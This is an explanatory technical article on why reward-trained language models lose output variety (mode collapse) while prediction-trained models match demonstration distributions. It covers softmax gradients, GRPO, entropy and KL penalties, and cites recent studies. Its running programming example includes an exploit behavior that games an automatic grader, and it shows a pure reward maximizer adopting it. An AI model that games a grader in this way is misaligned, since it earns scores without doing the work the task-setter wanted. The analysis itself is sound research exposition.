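# Mode Collapse in Reward-Trained Policies and Distribution Matching in Predictors

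## What do predicting behavior and maximizing a reward each ask of a model?

Mode collapse occurs when a machine-learning model concentrates on a few behaviors and loses others that are as good or were as common. Researchers have documented it in many models trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model so that its behavior earns a higher numerical score, the reward. Prediction training instead aims for distribution matching, which means reproducing the probabilities of a stated target, in the simplest case how often people choose each behavior. Most language models in use today are trained first to predict a very large body of text and then on rewards or human preferences, and this later stage often reduces their variety.

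Both kinds of training adjust a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability in a given situation. For a chess program, the situation is a position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole reply. Demonstrations are records of what people did in such situations, and the demonstration distribution is how often they chose each behavior in a given situation. A predictor is a policy trained only to raise the probability of what the demonstrators did or wrote. It becomes an actor when someone samples moves or words from its probabilities and uses them.

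### Learning from records and learning from scores

In prediction training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand. The average of these losses is called the cross-entropy, or log loss. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the standard recipe for language models, in which an optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step to lower these losses over a large dataset.

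In reward training, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and the update changes the output's probability according to that number. This requires no record of what anyone did. The score can come from the result of a game or from an automatic check such as a unit test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person prefers. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm Korbak presents, each sampled output moves the parameters in the direction that makes that output more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. Prediction training also moves the parameters to make particular outputs more probable, but those outputs come from the demonstrators instead of the model, and each one counts equally.

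Chess has both kinds of system. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes choosing the best move from predicting the move a human will play. Engines such as Stockfish and Leela (an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself) are built for the first task. For the second, the researchers trained Leela's network design on human games from the website Lichess and left out the search through future moves. The resulting model, Maia, predicted human moves much more accurately than either engine. Weakening an engine by limiting its search depth did not make it a good model of weak players. Among fifteen versions of Stockfish with different depth limits, the stronger versions better predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

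Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, have since used one network design both to predict human moves and to play to win. After training on human games, it predicts the player's actual move in 57.1% of test positions. Inside the chess engine Leela, it added more than 100 points of Elo, the usual chess rating. The network's design therefore does not determine which kind of policy results. Leela is not a pure case of reward maximization, though, because its network also learns by prediction. It trains on the move distributions that the engine's own search produced in self-play, and the pressure to win comes through that search.

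In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model, a predictor, spread its answers fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. Four versions with further training preferred 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own instruction-following version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the answers from these versions were roughly ten times or more farther from an even spread than the base model's.

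That result illustrates the contrast but doesn't isolate its cause. Only one of the four training recipes included reinforcement learning. The others used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further prediction training on chosen examples, methods that learn from better and worse answers, or both. The test also compared the models' answers with an even spread, not with human behavior. People asked for a random number also favor 7, so a perfect predictor of human answers would have failed this test to some extent.

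### Four behaviors

To illustrate the difference, suppose that programmers are given a task and an automatic grader scores their solutions. Behaviors A and B are sound solutions, and C half works. X is an exploit, meaning a behavior that scores well because of an error in the reward rather than because it is good. It makes the grader give full marks to a program that does nothing useful.

| Behavior | Share of demonstrations | Score | True worth |
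|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 9.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

Prediction training uses only the column of shares, and reward training uses only the column of scores. Neither uses the last column, which gives the value of each behavior to whoever set the task.

### Why log loss leads back to the demonstrators

Write p(y) for the share of demonstrators who choose behavior y, and π(y) for the probability that the policy gives it. The average log loss is

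L(π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y),

where the sum runs over all behaviors. Now add a very small amount of probability, δ, to one behavior. The loss falls by about δ × p(y)/π(y). This gain is large when the policy gives y much less probability than the demonstrators do, and it shrinks as π(y) grows. Suppose the policy starts with 25% on each behavior. The ratio p/π is then 2.4 for A, 1.2 for B, about 0.4 for C and 0.004 for X, so shifting probability from X to A lowers the loss fast. Such shifts keep paying until the ratio is the same for every behavior. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, equal ratios can only mean that π equals p.

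The full proof is hardly longer. The gap between the policy's loss and the loss of a policy that equals p is

L(π) − L(p) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/π(y)].

For any positive t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π(y)/p(y) and averaging over the demonstrations shows that the gap is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Statisticians knew the principle long before language models, from the problem of paying weather forecasters. A scoring rule is strictly proper when only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that such rules encourage honest forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest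 forecaster could not game, and they list the logarithmic score among the strictly proper ones. They also state the version that prediction training relies on, in which the forecast depends on the situation. The expected loss is then lowest only when the forecast matches the true distribution in every situation, except for a set of situations with probability zero.

The logarithm in the scoring rule, not the use of human data, keeps a predictor from collapsing onto one choice. Suppose the training program scored a predictor by the plain probability it had given to the demonstrated behavior. Its average score would be Σ p(y)π(y), and the best policy would put all its probability on A, the most common choice, even though it was still learning from human data.

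For the same reason, the 57.1% in the chess study is weak evidence about variety. It measures how often the model's prediction matched the move played. In the four-behavior case, a model that always predicts A scores 60%, the same as the ideal predictor's top guess. No single guess could score higher, because the demonstrators themselves differ.

All of this describes the minimum of the loss under the true demonstration distribution. A real training set is only a sample from that distribution, and a sample of 500 demonstrations would contain no instance of X about 61% of the time. How closely real predictors approach this minimum is an empirical question.

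### Why expected reward leads to a top-scoring behavior

The usual objective in reward training is the average score of what the policy does. With R(y) for the score of behavior y, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y).

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start their analysis from this sum, in which each score is multiplied by the policy's probability of earning it. The sum is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point from C to X adds 0.005 to the average score whether X had a probability of 1% or 98% before. The gain does not shrink as it does with the log loss, so shifting more probability toward a better-scoring behavior always raises the average score.

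A policy's average reward can never exceed the highest score available. A policy that always performs a top-scoring behavior reaches that maximum, and any policy that leaves some probability on a lower-scoring behavior falls below it. If several behaviors tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good. If X is removed from the example, always doing A, always doing B and any mixture of the two all average 0.8. The objective therefore permits variety but does not reward it. Training tends to lose one of the tied behaviors anyway, and the reason has to do with the training dynamics.

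Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a single text is best, the optimal policy for a language model produces only that text. They stress that this would be the optimum even if the trainer could try every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They say a generative model should capture a diverse range of samples, while a policy should choose the best action, and that under the ordinary objective of maximizing reward, a language model is treated as a policy.

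In the four-behavior case, the ideal predictor copies the demonstration shares. Its mean score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.7705. Its mean worth is 0.7695, because X adds 0.001 to the score but nothing to the worth. The pure maximizer always does X, so its score is 1 and its worth is 0.

The maximizer does badly because it concentrates on the behavior with the highest score, and that behavior happens to be worthless. A policy that always did A would have a score and a worth of 0.8 each, slightly better than the predictor on both. The predictor avoids X only because the demonstrators did. If half of them had used X, the ideal predictor would use it half the time.

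One of the linearity argument's two conditions is that the objective contains only the score. Trainers often subtract a KL penalty, which makes the objective nonlinear. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, and its strength determines where the policy ends up between copying the demonstrators and always doing X.

The other condition is that each behavior has a fixed score, regardless of the policy's probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors against an attentive opponent violates it. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time regardless, always playing paper is best. If the opponent can work out the policy's probabilities, always playing paper loses every round, and the safe policy is to play each move a third of the time. West and Potts had their models play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the likeliest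 move. An evenly random player would have broken even. Among the larger models, with 70 billion parameters, the base version lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and Meta's instruction-following version lost 50 more.

### Entropy, mode collapse and the two divergences

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

Entropy is zero when one behavior has all the probability and highest when all behaviors are equally likely. Using natural logarithms, the four demonstration shares have an entropy of 0.90, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four behaviors. The pure maximizer's entropy is 0.

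Entropy can fall without mode collapse. If a policy dropped C and X but kept A and B in their old proportion of two to one, its entropy would be 0.64, below the demonstrators' 0.90, but it would still produce both sound solutions. Dropping B as well would be mode collapse, because B is exactly as good as A.

The term *mode collapse* comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. *Modes* are the peaks of the data distribution, such as the ten kinds of handwritten digit. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) illustrates mode collapse with a generator that ends up drawing only sixes. For policies, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses a working criterion based on reward, under which a solution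 is multimodal if all high-reward samples have a high probability. A policy that neglects C could meet this criterion even though it has lost a behavior that one person in ten used in the demonstrations.

Comparing a policy with a target takes a divergence, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions. With the demonstration distribution p as the target, the forward KL is

KL(p || π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/π(y)].

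The weights are the target's probabilities, so this sum is large when the policy omits what the target contains. The reverse KL is

KL(π || p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/p(y)].

Here the weights are the policy's own probabilities, and the sum is large when the policy does what the target hardly ever does.

The forward KL has already appeared, as the gap between the policy's log loss and the best possible loss. Rearranging that equation gives

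L(π) = H(p) + KL(p || π).

The entropy of the demonstrations does not depend on the policy, so minimizing cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the forward KL to the demonstrators. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that on a finite dataset, this equivalence holds exactly for the frequencies in the training set. Even a perfect predictor has a loss equal to the entropy of the demonstrations, which is 0.90 in the example.

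The same departures score very differently under the two directions. In the first two rows below, the remaining behaviors keep their old proportions to one another.

| Policy | Forward KL to demonstrators | Reverse KL to demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Does C 0.1% of the time instead of 9.9% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Does X 10% of the time instead of 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Always does A | infinite | 0.51 |
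| Always does X | infinite | 6.91 |

The forward KL heavily penalizes a model for nearly abandoning a behavior that a tenth of the demonstrators used, while the reverse KL penalizes it only lightly. The opposite holds when a model takes up a behavior that was very rare among the demonstrators. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) states this asymmetry more strongly, describing the forward KL as insensitive to probability that a model places where the data have almost none. A low log loss is therefore weak evidence that a predictor never does anything strange.

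Because of this asymmetry, forward KL is usually called "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking". These labels suggest a simple explanation of why reward training collapses, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute it. In any case, neither label describes the plain expected reward, because that objective contains no target distribution.

### When one answer is what the user wants

Some tasks call for a policy that concentrates its probability on one answer. A calculator, for example, should answer 408 to 17 × 24 every time. If 90% of the people in the demonstrations got the product right, the ideal predictor would sample a wrong answer one time in ten, while a maximizer with a correct reward would eliminate the wrong answers. West and Potts make a related distinction between typical benchmark questions, which a single correct answer can satisfy, and tasks such as random number generation that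 require a distribution of answers.

It is less clear whether a model needs a full distribution over outputs for translation and summarization. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for caring only about the best output for a given document, but they give two reasons for keeping the distribution. First, it provides a measure of the model's uncertainty, which matters when a mistake would have serious consequences. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and even a user who wants one answer can get a substantially better one by comparing many samples, for example by drawing several chains of reasoning and taking the answer on which most of them agree.

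## Why does reward maximization drop behaviors that score equally well?

Any mix of equally rewarded behaviors has the same expected reward, but trained policies tend to settle on one of them. This happens because the size of each behavior's update depends on how common that behavior already is.

### The gradient of a softmax policy

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The same function can describe a choice among whole behaviors. With z_a for the logit of behavior a,

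π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_k).

Raising z_a increases π_a at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) and lowers every other probability π_k at the rate π_k π_a. Putting these rates into the mean reward J = Σ π_k r_k gives

∂J/∂z_a = π_a r_a − π_a Σ π_k r_k = π_a (r_a − J).

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is the behavior's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to the whole expression, so among behaviors with the same positive advantage, the more common ones get larger logit increases.

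The log of the ratio π_a/π_b equals z_a − z_b. If a and b both earn r, it changes at the rate

(π_a − π_b)(r − J).

As long as the policy still sometimes does something that earns less than a and b, their reward r exceeds the mean reward J, and the more common of the two becomes more likely relative to the other. Take three behaviors D, E and F with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where D and E earn 1 and F earns 0. The mean reward is 0.8. One step of size 1 changes D's logit by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, E's by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and F's by 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16.

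| | D | E | F | Ratio of D to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.67 |
| After one softmax gradient step | 53.1% | 30.6% | 16.4% | 1.73 |
| After one multiplicative step | 57.2% | 34.3% | 8.4% | 1.67 |

The last row uses a different rule, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the results to add up to 1. D and E are both multiplied by e, so their ratio stays the same. The natural policy gradient makes this kind of update when the policy is stored as a plain table of probabilities. It maximizes the same expected reward without changing the ratio between D and E, so the drift in the middle row comes from the objective and the softmax gradient together.

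The drift is also slow because its rate has r − J as a factor. In this example, r − J is the remaining share of F, which shrinks during training. With exact gradients, the ratio of D to E passes 2 after six steps, but takes about 640 steps to reach 10 and around 70,000 to reach 100. If F had been absent from the start, J would equal 1 and the policy would not change. Exact gradients therefore explain the direction of the drift better than the speed at which real policies lose variety.

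### Drift from finite samples

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. Suppose that only D and E remain, at 50% each, and that both earn 1. The exact gradient is zero, but the simplest form of REINFORCE samples one of them and makes it more probable. If it samples D, a step of size 0.5 takes D from 50% to 62%, which makes D more likely to be the next sample too. The log ratio of their probabilities doesn't change on average, but nothing pulls it back toward balance.

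Each new batch of demonstrations in prediction training pulls the predictor back toward how often the demonstrators use each behavior. In reward training, the policy generates its own data, so an accidental imbalance between equally rewarded behaviors carries over into the next batch.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) show that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty term, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just generated. They also prove that once a policy has stopped making mistakes, its expected distance from an even spread over the correct choices never decreases from one training step to the next.

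Researchers trained a small transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 nodes, where many pairs of nodes have several valid routes between them. After supervised training, they continued with policy gradients and counted how many different correct paths the model produced in 100 attempts at the same pair. The count kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%, until the model produced a single path per pair. Further training then lowered accuracy on pairs it had not seen. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step instead of reinforcing sampled answers, kept the valid next steps about equally likely when the researchers rewarded individual steps. When they rewarded only complete correct paths, Q-learning failed almost entirely.

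Most recent work on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In a group of eight with five D, two E and one F, each success scores 1/8 above the average, so five samples raise the probability of D and two raise that of E. A correct approach missing from the group gets no such increase and loses probability as the others gain. An approach with a probability of 5% is missing from a group of sixteen 44% of the time. If all eight answers succeed, each reward equals the average and the question contributes no update. The continued decline that Wang and colleagues found at perfect accuracy depends on their using the raw reward, without subtracting an average.

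*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes the same loop in terms of exploration. In its account, reinforcing successes narrows the policy, so it finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even smaller set.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the factor π_a in the gradient. They analyze tasks that give a reward only at the end, model the final outcome as a single softmax choice, and follow the exact gradient in continuous time. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j, they prove that the log ratio of the probabilities changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. This is the expression derived above, written in their notation.

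The paper's abstract claims more than the theorem supports when it says that the log ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, so that collapse is exponential and inevitable regardless of the optimization algorithm. That linear relationship is a property of the multiplicative rule, under which equally scoring behaviors survive. Under the softmax gradient, a better outcome can even become rarer for a while. In the earlier four-behavior example, starting from the demonstrators' shares, the logit of A rises at 0.6 × 0.0295 = 0.018 and that of X at 0.001 × 0.2295 = 0.0002, so X at first becomes rarer although it has the highest score. It takes over only much later. The claim that entropy bonuses make no difference also needs qualification, because a bonus adds its own term to the gradient, and the equation then no longer describes the training.

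Their proposed fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ r_k.

For two tied outcomes, the more common one now gains more slowly, so the ratio of their probabilities moves back toward 1. This stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. D, E and F would end at 50%, 50% and 0%. But the policy no longer maximizes expected reward. In the four-behavior example, it would choose the half-working C 16% of the time.

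In practice, the researchers estimate the probabilities from the group of samples. If six of eight answers are D and two are E, each D counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each E as 1/0.25 = 4. The average is 2, so the update makes D less probable and E more probable, although both are correct.

They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations and all the valid ones are known. After training the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they measured the share of valid hypotheses that its samples recovered.

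| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The differences are large, but the researchers do not report the model's recovery rate before reward training, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from GRPO removing variety and how much from the new method adding it. A small grid world provides better evidence that GRPO removes variety. It has two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, then moved almost entirely to the one with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus. Scaling the rewards kept the policy reaching both outcomes.

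The method needs groups large enough to estimate how often each outcome occurs. With groups of four, recovery on the causal task was only 17.6%, little better than ordinary GRPO. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same outcome. Nearly every sampled essay or long proof is unique, so all the answers would have the same estimated frequency and the correction would cancel out unless someone first grouped them by approach.

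### Collapse onto one strategy

One way to form such groups is to look at how answers affect each other during training. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) computes the gradient of each answer's log probability and takes the inner product for each pair of answers. A positive value means that reinforcing one answer also makes the other more probable. The paper defines a strategy as a set of answers that reinforce each other and respond similarly to updates on answers outside the set. Among correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, pairs that used the same recognizable method reinforced each other much more strongly than pairs that used different methods.

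The main theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, when they are used with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check that returns 1 or 0. It shows that after an initial period, with high probability, the policy puts nearly all its probability for a given question on a single strategy. The theorem assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 and that the sampling policy is refreshed at every step. It also requires long answers and a small learning rate, in a particular relation to each other. Answers of about a thousand tokens and a learning rate of one in a million would meet this requirement.

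Relying on one correct method doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. To explain why accuracy sometimes falls abruptly late in training, the researchers add a second theorem, which gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs across a test set to reach a given accuracy. If training leaves the model with fewer, its accuracy falls below that level. The theorem applies only when the questions have diverse answers. GPQA, a set of science questions with four choices each, doesn't meet this condition, and the researchers accept that a model can concentrate on a few strategies there without losing accuracy.

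They saw abrupt drops on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in two model families and under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The gradients of the sampled answers became more closely aligned before the drops. To counter the concentration, they developed Mesh Learning, which uses prompts to suggest four different methods for each question and adds a term that holds back whichever method is growing fastest. With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning reached 56.7% accuracy on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe. GRPO with the same suggested methods but without the balancing term stayed at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain.

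Some of the other gains are very small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, improved from 10.0% to 13.3% on the same test. The competition has 30 problems and the researchers scored four attempts at each, so that is four more correct answers out of 120.

Not every sudden drop in accuracy needs the two theorems to explain it. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all samples then failed, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. Losing strategies may also have contributed.

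### Is performance bought with entropy?

Researchers more often track entropy than strategies, because the model's token probabilities are enough to compute it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between a model's average token entropy H and its performance R during training:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

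where a and b are constants fitted to the run. The quantity exp(H) can be read as the effective number of equally likely tokens, so performance rises in a straight line as that number falls. It cannot fall below one, which is its value when H is zero. The formula therefore predicts a ceiling of b − a, and the researchers concluded that a model trades entropy for performance until the entropy runs out.

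Cui and colleagues studied eleven models from four families, trained with several algorithms and without a KL penalty. They report that the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training.

Their explanation of the fall in entropy follows from the softmax gradient. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it step by step for a single choice. For a small step of size η, the change in entropy is approximately

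ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π_a, π_a (r_a − J)),

with the covariance taken over the policy's own choices. Entropy falls when the likely choices also have the higher advantages. It can rise when an unlikely choice turns out well. In the example with D, E and F, the formula predicts a fall of 0.032, and the actual fall is 0.035, from 1.030 to 0.995. Cui and colleagues found the covariance mostly positive throughout training, which fits the steady decline they observed.

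They also proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for the training software verl gives average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. These gains complicate the idea of a fixed exchange, since a run that follows the original curve could not exceed that curve's ceiling.

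Later experiments support part of the claim. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a GRPO run stopped improving at around step 175, after losing most of its entropy, while a run with controlled entropy kept improving. This is consistent with the idea that a very narrow policy has little new to learn from. It does not follow that a model has to give up entropy to improve.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether gains in performance require a loss of entropy. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an early dip, entropy returned to roughly that level and stayed near it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. If gains required a loss of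 entropy, this run should have improved very little.

They also measured rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy. If models generally gained performance by losing entropy, these correlations would be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, 0.09 on MATH500 and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. The fitted curve thus seems to describe runs in which nobody intervenes on entropy, but it does not hold in general.

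How an algorithm limits its updates can determine whether entropy falls. GRPO usually clips its updates so that they stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20%. A successful token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to only about 1.2% in one round. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one unchanged, entropy increased during training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes opposite effects to the two limits, because the upper one restricts how much probability rare successes can gain and the lower one restricts how much unsuccessful choices can lose.

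A simplified model in *STARE* (2026) suggests that entropy falls when training reweights its updates less strongly than a certain threshold, and rises when it reweights them more strongly. In this model, the change reinforces itself in either direction, so a fixed correction meant to keep entropy up could overshoot.

Low entropy does not always mean poor accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared several training methods and found that their accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking. One method brought entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Both figures come from taking the model's most probable token at each step, so a policy can score well with a single good approach per problem. In the *Clip-Low* experiments, which drew 32 answers per question, entropy was strongly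 associated with the chance that at least one answer was correct but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

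## Does a penalty for leaving the original model preserve variety?

The KL penalty protects variety better in theory than in practice. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is the model before reward training and usually a predictor. This could counter the drift toward one of several equally good behaviors. At the exact optimum, equally rewarded behaviors keep the proportions they had in the reference model. But at commonly used penalty weights, behaviors that score slightly worse almost disappear, and real training runs often miss the optimum.

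### The optimum of the penalized objective

With π_ref for the reference model's probabilities, the usual objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π || π_ref).

The regularization strength β is the weight of the penalty. Because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the two terms combine into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a distribution:

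G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of G, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || G).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals G, so G is the only optimum. G reweights each behavior's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, which is called exponential tilting. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that reward training with this penalty is a form of distribution matching, with G as the target.

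The table below applies the formula to the programming example, using the demonstrators' shares as the reference model. It omits X, which the tilt would increasingly favor as β falls.

| β | A (score 0.8) | B (score 0.8) | C (score 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.1% | 30.0% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 61.6% | 30.8% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 32.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 33.3% | about 1 in 10^14 |

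With a large β, the trained model stays close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, only the top-scoring behaviors remain, but A is still twice as common as B. That ratio is the only optimal one for any β above zero.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(R/β) is the evidence, and G is the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal according to the reward. In the example, the prior odds of A against C are about 6 to 1. At β = 0.1 the evidence favors A by a factor of 20, so the posterior odds are about 122 to 1.

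Nobody can compute this posterior directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over all possible texts. Training approximates it by reducing KL(π || G), which is called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues use this interpretation to explain why models trained with the penalty keep the fluency and diversity of the original. They also use it to distinguish between choosing a target that does not express what people want and approximating a good target badly.

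They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β, which is a serious gap because β determines how strong the evidence is. At β = 0.001, the evidence for A over C is a factor of e^300, or about 10^130, which would outweigh almost any prior. On the Bayesian reading, then, the penalty can preserve the original variety, but whether it does depends on how β compares with the differences in reward.

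### Small reward gaps and rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues examined this dependence by comparing two outputs at a time. Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

log [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better output becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as the other. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes it only 2.7 times as probable. The lower value is realistic, since *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as the setting DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. An entropy bonus without a reference model has the same exponential effect. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions, a weak penalty let the policy collapse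 onto the highest-reward action, while a strong one kept more of the good actions but also left more probability on poor ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does. But a nonzero probability can be so small, such as 10^-43, that the action would never appear in a sample in practice.

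When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. Lowering β makes the policy more accurate but doesn't change that ratio.

This preserves variety if the aim is to keep the original model's mixture of correct answers, but not by GX-Chen and colleagues' criterion, which requires all high-reward outputs to have a high probability. The published version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), lists equal verifiable rewards among the settings where the objective itself reduces diversity. With equal rewards, though, the optimum concentrates on one correct answer only if the original model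 already strongly favored it over the others.

In absolute terms, rare correct answers become more common at the optimum. With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, which is never below 1. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is small, the factor is about 5, so a correct method with a probability of 1% rises to 5%. The chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, known as pass@k, therefore cannot fall on the training questions if training reaches the optimum. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that pass@k often declines even as the accuracy of single answers improves, and they blame the standard penalty. The optimum cannot explain such declines on the training questions, so either training missed the optimum or what the model learned transferred badly to new questions.

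When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output ends up more probable. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common output has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13.

| β | Probability of the rarer, better output relative to the common one |
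|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.01 | about 10^10 |

In their simulation, the preference switched at a β between 0.10 and 0.15, as predicted. But one value of β can balance only one combination of reward gap and reference ratio. A model that answers thousands of questions has many such combinations, so no single value of β could keep all its good answers about equally likely.

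### Why real runs miss the optimum

In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favored before training.

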